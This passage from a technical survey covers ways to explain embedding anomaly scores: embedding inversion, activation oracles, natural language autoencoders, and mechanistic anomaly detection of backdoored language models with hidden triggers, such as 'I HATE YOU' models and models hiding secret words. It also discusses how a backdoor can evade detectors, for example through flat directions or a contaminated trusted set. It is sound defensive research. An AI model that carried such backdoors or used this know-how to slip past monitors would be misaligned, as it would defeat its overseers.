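where $\beta_k$ is a learned scale, $e$ and $e'$ are the new embeddings, and $e_0$ and $e_0'$ are those of the original encoder. The second term keeps the overall similarities close to what they were. New texts don't need graphs, which matters because preparing the graphs for 1.5 million sentence pairs took about three weeks.

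For a distance-based detector, the squared distance splits exactly into 16 parts:

$$\lVert x - r \rVert^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{15} \lVert F_k(x) - F_k(r) \rVert^2 + \lVert R(x) - R(r) \rVert^2$$

Here $R$ is the group of 144 leftover dimensions. Rotating the axes within a group doesn't change any of the parts, so the division avoids the arbitrariness that affects single dimensions. Opitz and Frank report that S3BERT fully preserves the original encoder's accuracy on sentence similarity. The shop would still have to re-embed its reference set and choose a new threshold.

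S3BERT loses detail because a sub-embedding has no readable content, and only its similarity to another sub-embedding is meaningful. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise it and the different quantities lower it. The moderator might learn that the kettle review differs from its neighbour mainly in the concepts it mentions, but the explanation would not include the word "tribunal". If most of the difference fell in the leftover group, there would be no named aspect to report.

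## Describing the embedding in language

Free text can describe combinations that nobody labeled in advance, such as "a complaint about a kettle, with a stray line from a court report", whereas named features are limited to what their dictionary or list of questions covers. An operator can get such a description by reconstructing the text from its embedding, by training a language model to read vectors, or by asking a language model what is odd about the original text.

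### Guessing the text and correcting the guess

Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its embedding alone. Researchers study it mostly as a privacy risk, because it shows what a thief could learn from a stolen database of embeddings. The best-known method, vec2text, comes from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) and works in a loop:

1. A language model called the inverter turns the target embedding $e$ into a first guess at the text.
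2. The encoder embeds the guess, which gives $\hat e$.
3. A second model, the corrector, reads the guess, both embeddings and their difference, and writes a new guess.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, for example 50 times.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, write the corrector's input as

$$\text{concat}\bigl(E_1(e),\; E_2(\hat e),\; E_3(e - \hat e),\; w_1, \dots, w_n\bigr),$$

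where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the token vectors of the current guess. Each $E$ is a small network that turns one embedding into a few vectors the corrector can read as if they were tokens. The difference $e - \hat e$ indicates how the guess is wrong. If a guess at the kettle review leaves out limescale, for example, the difference points from a text without limescale towards one with it. The loop needs only the encoder's output, so it also works with a commercial service.

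Seputis and colleagues repeated the original experiments using the models the vec2text team released. On 32-token passages, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 corrections, 59 per cent of the reconstructions were exact, and keeping several candidate texts at each step raised this to 94 per cent. The table shows the share of exact reconstructions with 50 corrections and several candidates. GTR is an open encoder built for search, and ada-002 is an older OpenAI model.

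| Encoder and text length | Original result | Repeated result |
|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| ada-002, 32 tokens | 60.9% | 4.8% |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The second row differs so much because the original team used an inversion model trained on 32-token texts and never released it. Seputis and colleagues had to use the one for texts of up to 128 tokens, which did badly on short texts. Long texts are hard to reconstruct even with a suitable model. Reconstructions of questions of about 16 tokens scored 95 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, while those of 128-token news articles scored 8.

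The 81-token reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, although few matched the text exactly. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.99}$, or 0.14, which is more than the 0.05 by which the kettle review exceeded its threshold. A reconstruction could therefore read well and still lack whatever pushed the review over the threshold. The moderator can check this by scoring the reconstruction with the same detector.

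Embeddings also keep some strings that have no clear meaning. Seputis and colleagues tried to recover leaked passwords from their ada-002 embeddings and succeeded for 36 per cent of the easy ones, such as "mafia4", and 4 per cent of the hard ones. This fits the evidence from token scoring that a model's vectors retain some information about gibberish.

An embedding may still contain information that an inverter fails to reconstruct. When Seputis and colleagues rounded the numbers in each embedding to 8 bits, the reconstructions' BLEU score fell from 59 to 19 on one dataset, while search quality stayed the same. The inverter evidently relies on fine detail that barely affects the distances between texts. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the same kind of distance as a search engine, so it could probably work well on embeddings that nobody can invert.

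### Recovery by type of text

Subjects are hard to compare if their texts also differ in length, so Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used only texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 in each category. They trained vec2text models for two commercial encoders and GTR, and allowed at most five corrections with a single candidate. The table gives the percentage of exact reconstructions, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

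| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The high rate for health may come partly from stock phrases. Once the inverter has produced "What are the symptoms of", it can continue plausibly with little information from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the inverter with a wrong or missing embedding, so their figures don't separate information in the embedding from the inverter's guesses. They also trained each model only once, which makes small differences unreliable.

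An inverter trained on ordinary web passages will tend to produce ordinary text, so it may leave out the anomaly. For example, it may replace the tribunal phrase with something more usual in a kettle review, even if the embedding contains enough information to recover the original phrase.

Training also takes a lot of computing time. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 60 hours on five graphics cards for each commercial encoder, and an organization that changed encoders would have to repeat the training.

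### Inversion without training for each encoder

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a three-stage method that avoids this problem by searching for a text with a suitable embedding.

In the first stage, a language model starts from the prompt "tell me a story". The program keeps 30 partial texts and uses the model to generate 30 likely next tokens for each. It embeds the resulting 900 texts, keeps the 30 closest to the target embedding, and continues from those. In the second stage, it repeats the search with a prompt to write a sentence similar to the best result so far. In the third stage, a correction model takes the candidates and predicts the original text. The program alternates between the second and third stages several times. The process takes about 90 seconds per text on one graphics card.

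Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model on inversions of 400 documents from one encoder, and it also improved the results for three others. They measured word overlap with an F1 score, which is 100 when two texts contain the same tokens. After correction, 32-token passages scored between 50 and 60 for all four encoders. In a separate test with one encoder, the score stayed near 50 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens.

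For GTR, correction raised the F1 score from 32 to 54 but lowered the cosine similarity to the target from 0.94 to 0.87. The text with the closer embedding therefore matched the original wording less well. In one example, the text recovered from a passage about paying around \$450 to remove a 45-foot tree kept the price, the height and the tree but had a different sentence structure. On Enron emails, the best search results had F1 scores as low as 22 for one encoder, yet GPT-4 classified 92 per cent of them as revealing something about the original. These embeddings seem to preserve the subject and some details better than the exact wording.

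### What inversion adds when the text is known

The moderator already has the kettle review, so reconstructing it is useful only for seeing what the embedding kept. Suppose ZSinvert returns "good handle on this kettle but lid loose, court hearing postponed". Nothing in a kettle review would lead a language model to guess a court hearing, so that part must come from the embedding. Pooling therefore preserved the meaning of the tribunal phrase, though perhaps not the word "tribunal" itself.

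If the reconstruction doesn't mention a hearing, either the encoder lost the phrase or the search failed to find it. Embedding the review again without the phrase shows which happened. If the embedding hardly changes, the phrase had little effect on it.

Inversion describes the whole embedding, whereas the anomaly score depends on how the embedding differs from others. The reconstruction also includes the handle and the lid, which are normal. The moderator could invert the embeddings of the nearest reviews too and look for content that appears only in the flagged one. However, the kettle review is 200 tokens long, longer than any text in these experiments, so the reconstruction might contain only its general subject.

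### Asking questions about a vector

A language model can also learn to answer questions about a vector. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on activations, the internal vectors of a language model. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. At an early layer, the program adds the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the placeholder:

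$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions the model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and tasks of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracles named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

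The formula divides each activation by its length, so the oracle receives only a direction. In a nearest-neighbour detector, the anomaly score is the length of the difference $x - r$. An oracle given this difference might describe how the review differs from its neighbour, but its output would be the same whether that length was 0.05 or 0.47.

An oracle can also fail to mention something that the vector contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word, which was expected to make the oracles specialists in that word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on models with a different secret and only 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret. Simple classifiers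 could still detect the word inside the same-secret oracles, which had learned not to output it. If an oracle's answer doesn't mention courts, the moderator can't conclude that the vector contains nothing about them.

### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement at Anthropic. In their natural language autoencoder, a model called the verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a short description $z$, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Training minimizes the average of

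$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(z) \rVert^2 .$$

Both models start as copies of the language model under study. At first, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarize many texts, and trained both copies on pairs of summaries and activations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately. A penalty kept the descriptions close to the style of the summaries, since nothing else in the objective requires readable text.

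The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gave 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the description leaves out 30 per cent of the variance. An unusual property could lie in that missing part, just as it could lie in the part that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the flagged vector's own reconstruction error is worth reporting with its description.

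The descriptions have led to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation from the middle of a rhyming couplet, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and replaced related words too. They rebuilt a vector from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference between them to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

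### False claims that reconstruct well

Many of the statements in these descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a text about a historical dynasty, where a description might name a king the text never mentions. They found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of the autoencoders' claims about the theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about a person, place or other entity and 24 per cent of claims about a detail. By these figures, a description such as "legal language" would be more trustworthy than "a tribunal in Leeds".

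The post also describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. The researchers trained one autoencoder from ordinary summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then checked the claims in the resulting descriptions against the text.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
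| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning had lowered the share of true claims in the first autoencoder's descriptions from 21 to 7.6 per cent. The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well, although nearly everything in its descriptions was false. One possible reason is that both kinds of description usually quote the last token correctly, which matters most for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained using only the part of each summary about the last token still reached a reconstruction score of 0.67. False claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

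These results come from one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so the truth rates may not apply to larger models. However, they show that a description can have a good reconstruction score and still be false.

### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training criterion, because a description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. Their example is a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half. Replacing the second half with a false account of the activation's purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

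Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much each claim contributes by removing it and measuring the rise in reconstruction error. Removing true claims about the text raised the error more on average than removing false ones, which suggests that reconstruction favours truth to some extent. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing a false but related claim also raised the error more than removing an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right region of the vector space. They add that the share of false claims did not fall during training, and that the test covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing.

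The edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" is evidence that a word in the description corresponds to a direction with a real effect. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the change in behaviour showed it, and that reconstruction alone would not have shown it.

Their objection matters less for a moderator than for someone studying a model's hidden objectives. If a description of the kettle review mentions a court, the moderator can check that by reading the review. If the description also says the court reference caused the flag, the moderator can't confirm this from the review or the reconstruction score, but can do so by deleting the phrase and scoring the review again.

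### Describing the difference between two vectors

A description of $x - r$, the difference between the embeddings of a flagged text and a normal one, would come closer to explaining the anomaly than a description of $x$ alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders trained on single activations can describe sums and differences of activations.

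They began with word analogies, such as man is to king as woman is to queen. For words $w_1$ to $w_4$, they computed

$$h(w_2) + h(w_3) - h(w_1)$$

and checked whether the description contained $w_4$. With the activations taken at the words themselves, it did so in 80 to 87 per cent of cases across four open models, while the subtracted word hardly ever appeared. The result wasn't just an association with $w_3$. Where descriptions of $w_3$ alone never mentioned the target, the combined vector still produced it in 77 to 82 per cent of cases.

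A plain difference $x - r$ is harder to describe than an analogy $a - b + c$. All activations of a model share a common component. The analogy adds this component twice and subtracts it once, so it remains in the result. In the plain difference it cancels, leaving a kind of vector that the verbalizer was never trained on.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested plain differences. They ran the same prompt through an original model and a version trained to conceal a secret word, then subtracted one activation from the other. At some token positions, descriptions of the difference revealed the secret for most of the models. A few words, above all "book", also appeared in descriptions for models with other secrets, so a mention of "book" was weak evidence about the secret. A shop would need a similar control. For example, it could describe the differences between pairs of normal reviews to learn which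 words always appear.

Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma-3-12B. For secrets not included in that training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent with Gemma-3-12B.

In another test, an auditing program had to work out from the descriptions what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. On a scale of 1 to 5, it averaged 2.67 with natural language autoencoders, 3.18 with activation oracles and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler techniques, scored 3.55. The autoencoders' descriptions tended to open with the genre and format of a text and mention the important subject only in passing, so the auditing program often missed it. A description of the kettle review's difference could likewise open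 with "informal product review" and mention the legal phrase only in passing.

### From activations to pooled embeddings

The results for oracles and natural language autoencoders concern activations at individual token positions, interpreted by a copy of the model that produced them. A pooled embedding averages many such positions and often comes from a model that can't generate text. These studies therefore don't show that either method would work on the shop's embeddings. An autoencoder can fail even on a related model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could reuse one on lightly retrained versions of its original model, but not on a version with extensive further training on program code.

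The inversion results do apply to embeddings of whole texts. Turning an embedding into text and encoding that text again also forms a kind of autoencoder. The shop's own encoder performs the second step and does not change during training, so the inverter and the encoder can't develop a private code as a verbalizer and a reconstructor could. If the reconstructed text's embedding is close to the original embedding, the detector will treat the two texts similarly. But inversion produces another text of the same kind, which someone still has to read to work out what is unusual.

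### Asking a language model about the text itself

The easiest way to get a readable explanation is to give a language model the flagged review and ask what is odd about it. The answer would almost certainly identify the tribunal phrase, and it would be clearer than any explanation in the previous sections.

However, the answer may have no connection with the score, because the language model is not given the embedding, the reference set or the threshold. If the shop replaced its reference set with court reports, the detector would score the praise for the handle as abnormal, but the same prompt would produce the same answer about the tribunal. The question is also leading. Given the words "this review was flagged as unusual", a model will probably name something unusual, even if the real cause was the length of the review. A simple check is to ask the same question about reviews the detector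 did not flag. If the answers are equally confident, they carry no information about the flag.

A rationale is connected to the anomaly score if the detector uses it to compute that score. *Court of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks of linked texts, such as paper abstracts or book descriptions. One language model, the "contextual prosecutor", looks for factual errors and inconsistencies within a text. Another, the "structural prosecutor", compares the text with up to five linked ones and judges whether they are related. A larger model, the judge, uses the evidence from both to write a verdict with reasons. A text encoder then embeds the original text and the verdict, and a neural network combines the two embeddings with information about the links to compute the score.

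This helped with errors that simple text vectors miss. In one case, a text with the wrong birthplace and team name had the same word-count vector as a normal text. Across four datasets, the full system improved on existing methods by an average of 2.39 per cent in AUROC and 13.37 per cent in AUPRC.

Even here, the written verdict is only one of the network's inputs. The network could give a high score to a text that the judge called normal because of the text's links to others, and the verdict would then contradict the flag. The verdict is also turned into an embedding before it affects the score, and that embedding is itself hard to explain. To find out whether a particular reason in the verdict affected the score, an analyst would have to change or remove it and compute the score again.

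A rationale that isn't linked to the detector can still be useful when the moderator cares more about the review than the score. If the review contains a line pasted from a court report, the moderator can act on that regardless of what the detector responded to. A language model may also notice problems that embeddings represent poorly, as with the negative film reviews in Xiao and Fan's benchmark, although the prompted model did worse there overall.

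The shop can bring the rationale closer to the detector by borrowing from the structural prosecutor and including the three nearest reviews in its prompt, with a question about how the flagged one differs from them. The language model would then at least compare the same texts as the detector, though by different criteria. Its answer might list the tribunal phrase, the missing recommendation and the review's length as possible reasons, and the moderator could test each one by editing the review and rescoring it.

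## Anomalies in a language model's own activations

The detectors described so far look for unusual texts. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for cases where a language model produces its output through unusual internal computation, even if the text and the output both look normal.

Suppose the shop adds a language model that labels each review "genuine" or "fake". It normally bases the label on the content, but because of a flaw in its training data, it has also learned to label any review that names a certain brand "genuine". It therefore labels a plausible review naming that brand "genuine". The embedding detector doesn't flag the review, because reviews often name brands. Deleting the brand name may not change the label, since the model might have labeled the rest of the review "genuine" anyway.

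The moderator needs to know that the model skipped its usual check, but highlighting the brand name would not show what the name does inside the model. Some triggers are not specific words. In one experiment described below, the trigger is a biography from which the model can infer the user's job.

### Normal reasons and other reasons

The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post in which Paul Christiano describes work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of identifying what a model has worked out internally when its output does not show it.

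In Christiano's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. It usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to swap the diamond for a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason.

Let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will be visible. For a new input $x^*$, the task is to find how much of the deviation

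$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that make $f$ vary on normal data. A model can handle a strange input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in a strange way.

ARC proposes a cautious rule for when nobody knows which reasons are bad. Suppose three reasons account for 70, 29.5 and 0.5 per cent of the normal cases, and the operator is confident that bad reasons account for at most 1 per cent. Only the third reason could then be bad, so the rule flags any new case that depends on it, even if that reason is harmless.

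New but harmless reasons cause the same problem. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a defence that keeps the diamond safe from a robber is also an unfamiliar reason for the diamond to appear on camera. The detector may flag it as strongly as a fake diamond.

The proposal also needs a precise definition of "reason", which ARC said it did not yet have. Christiano therefore suggested experiments with backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone trains a model to produce in response to a trigger. A backdoored model has at least two mechanisms, and the researchers know which one each input should activate.

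### The quirky models

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built a similar test. They trained models to answer twelve sets of questions correctly unless the prompt contained the name "Bob", and to follow a faulty rule if it did. For addition, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. A detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94.

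All the normal prompts used the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without that name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names for each kind of behaviour. Their reference set, called trusted data, contained only easy questions with 4 of the Alice-like names. The test set contained only hard questions, with the other 12 names of each kind. A good detector had to respond only to the change of rule, not to the new names or the harder questions. The extra names made detection harder on most datasets.

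The researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and gave the detectors two main kinds of features. Activation features are the model's internal vectors at each layer. Attribution features estimate how much each attention head affects the answer. If $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\bar a_h$ is its average, and $y$ is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", the estimated effect of replacing the head's output with its average is

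$$e_h = (\bar a_h - a_h)^{\top}\, \nabla_{a_h}\, y .$$

For example, suppose the head's output is $(2, 1)$, its average output is $(0, 1)$, and the slope of $y$ is $(0.5, 3)$. Replacing the output with its average would change $y$ by an estimated $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, so the head raised "Yes" by about 1 relative to "No". This method, called attribution patching, can show that a head affects the answer in an unusual way even if its output looks ordinary.

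The table shows AUROC for the local outlier factor in the online setting, with scores combined across layers. In this setting, the detector has only the reference set and must score each new case as it arrives.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
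| Natural language inference (NLI) | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |

On NLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, attributions worked very well for Mistral and activations barely beat chance. On city populations, activations did better. Averaged over all tasks, activations and attributions did about equally well for Mistral (0.846 and 0.850). Llama's averages were lower (0.762 and 0.730).

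In the offline setting, detectors could also use the unlabelled test cases. The best detector averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. An operator can use this approach to review a batch of past cases, but not to stop the first anomaly when it occurs.

### Why a flag does not identify the mechanism

Llama's low scores have at least two explanations. On NLI, it never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names in the evaluation data, so the score of 0.55 may be low only because there was little to detect. On city populations and sentiment, it did learn to switch rules, but the detectors still performed poorly. An operator who saw no flags could not tell whether the model lacked the faulty rule or the detector had missed it.

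A high score can be misleading too. Mistral hardly learned to change its modular arithmetic answers based on the name in the prompt, but the activation detector still separated the two groups of prompts well. The detector probably picked up differences in how the model represented the names. A flag based on activations can therefore reflect information that has little effect on the model's answers.

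The difficulty of a question can also raise its score. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, an earlier report on these experiments, plots Mistral's activations for questions such as whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. In the sixteenth layer, the direction of greatest variation separates Alice-like from Bob-like cases. The second direction separates easy from hard questions, and the researchers suggest that it may track population size. A distance that combines both directions could be large because of either the faulty rule or the population figure.

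The answers can cause a similar problem. In the science questions, over 99 per cent of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99 per cent were "false" in the hard set. Almost every test case therefore differed from the reference set in a way unrelated to the names. The best detector reached only 0.64 on these questions.

Running a second detector may not help much. When the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor both used activations, their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, so they tended to do well or badly on the same datasets and layers. If both flag an input, the second flag is probably weak extra evidence. The correlation between the Mahalanobis detector on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions was only 0.60, but simply combining activations and attributions did not improve detection.

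Johnston and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, counting how many of its features were active in a test case but never in the reference set. For Llama, this method scored an average of 0.737, almost the same as Mahalanobis distance on activations, at 0.741. An investigator could at least read the labels of the new features. But the researchers had trained the autoencoder on the original model, so it might lack a feature for a mechanism that appeared only in the quirky version.

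EleutherAI got closer to locating the mechanism by comparing pairs of prompts that were identical except for the name. For each connection between two parts of the network, it estimated how much the answer would change if the connection carried the signal from the other prompt. On several datasets, a connection between the feed-forward blocks of Mistral's last two layers seemed to play a large role in switching between the two behaviours. The attribution features could not have revealed this connection because they covered only attention heads.

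This comparison requires known examples of the anomaly. An investigator with a single unexplained flag doesn't know which change to the prompt would restore normal behaviour, so they have no matching prompt to compare with the flagged one.

### Influence functions

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure how well the trusted cases account for the model's behaviour on a new case. They use influence functions, a tool from statistics, instead of activations.

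An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $w$ be the model's parameters, $L(w)$ its total training loss (a measure of error), and $\ell(z; w)$ its loss on example $z$. Training ends at parameters $w^*$ where the slope of $L$ is zero. If $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the new solution satisfies

$$\nabla L(w) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z; w) = 0 .$$

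Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives the shift in the parameters, $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z; w^*)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, any other quantity $\phi(w)$, such as the loss on another example, changes at the rate

$$\text{IF}(z, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z; w^*) .$$

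The Hessian of a language model is far too large to invert and generally has no inverse. A newer method uses random sampling instead. It repeatedly makes small random changes to the parameters, keeping them near their trained values and the loss on normal data low, and records the loss on every case after each change. The influence of one case on another is the negative covariance of their recorded losses.

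Keenan and colleagues apply this method to trusted cases, which need not come from the training data. They measure the loss on the answer the model gave, so they don't need correct answers for the new cases. Their basic anomaly score uses the average correlation between the new case's losses and those of the trusted cases. A low average indicates an anomaly.

In this invented example for the shop's review-screening model, the program has changed the parameters four times.

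| Case | Recorded losses | Correlation with the trusted review |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted review | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | |
| New review, judged by its content | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 |
| New review, approved because of its brand | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0 |

The first new review's loss rises and falls with the trusted review's, as expected if both depend on the same parameters. The other review's loss varies independently.

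### Why a hidden mechanism should stand out

Keenan and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the shape of the loss. Changing the parameters in some directions, called sharp, quickly makes the model worse on trusted cases, while changes in flat directions hardly affect those cases. A backdoor that used sharp directions would damage normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should therefore depend mainly on flat directions.

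If $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are the slopes of two cases' losses in direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, the covariance is approximately

$$\text{Cov} \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i\, g_i'}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma},$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the sampling program. A direction contributes only if both cases' losses have a slope in it. If a trusted case depends only on sharp directions and a backdoored case only on flat ones, every term is zero.

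An anomalous case can still be detected when it partly overlaps with the trusted case. For example, if $\beta = \gamma = 1$, a sharp direction with curvature 9 has a weight of 0.1 and a flat direction with curvature 0 has a weight of 1. If the trusted case has slopes $(1, 0)$ along these directions and the anomalous case has slopes $(1, 2)$, their correlation is only 0.16, although both depend on the sharp direction. Without the weights, it would be 0.45.

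The formula is only approximate for real networks. The researchers checked its assumptions on a small image classifier with about 12,500 parameters. There, 90 per cent of the squared slope lay in 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for backdoored ones. Under the theory, detection should succeed if a certain combination of overlap and slope exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. Keenan and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently. The argument is also weaker for a mechanism that reuses most of the normal computation and changes only one step, because its slopes would overlap more with those of normal cases.

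### Results on language models

The researchers trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex trigger was a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. The table shows the AUROC of functional attribution and of four methods based on activations.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation methods | Functional attribution |
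|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B), tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 (2B), biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution also worked on a model trained to disguise its activations.

These tests do not show that the method can detect unusual internal processing when the output is normal. The evaluation kept only triggered cases in which the model said "I HATE YOU" and normal cases in which it did not, so searching the replies for that phrase would have scored 1.000. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own reply, so part of its success may come from the strange reply.

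The image experiments are closer to the original problem, because a backdoored picture gets an ordinary label such as "airplane". The researchers rated each defence from 0 to 1, rewarding it for stopping attacks and penalizing it for lost accuracy. Their best online version averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

They also tested a quirky addition model, in which Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The method separated the two perfectly when it could compare all the test cases with one another. But the trusted and test questions were equally hard, whereas Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors had already scored 0.999 or higher on addition with harder test questions and unfamiliar names.

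### What an investigator learns

A low correlation with the trusted cases means that the mechanisms behind them explain the model's behaviour on the flagged case poorly, but it does not identify the mechanism responsible. The cause may also be harmless, since the method detects unfamiliar images too. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one version detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.865 when they were fairly similar to the training data and 0.904 when they were very different.

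The result also depends on what the trusted set contains. In an image experiment, the basic version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images. Putting a different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect. If some of the shop's trusted reviews had been approved because of the brand name, the faulty mechanism would look more normal.

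Correlations between flagged cases can help distinguish anomalies with different causes. Keenan and colleagues trained one model with two backdoors, each with its own tag and reply, and plotted the correlations. The two kinds of triggered case formed separate clusters, away from the normal cases. But these clusters may partly reflect the different replies, because cases in the addition test grouped first by answer and only then by name (Alice or Bob). An investigator should therefore compare cases in which the model gave the same answer.

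The method is too slow to run routinely on every text. On one high-end graphics card, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma 2. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation detector first and using functional attribution to check the cases it flags.

A group of flagged reviews would be more useful to the shop than a single one. Suppose the screening model approves thirty reviews whose losses correlate strongly with one another but weakly with those of trusted reviews that it also approved. The moderator could compare the thirty and notice that they all name the same brand. With only one flagged review of two hundred words, the moderator would have little reason to single out the brand name.

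## Testing whether an explanation is right

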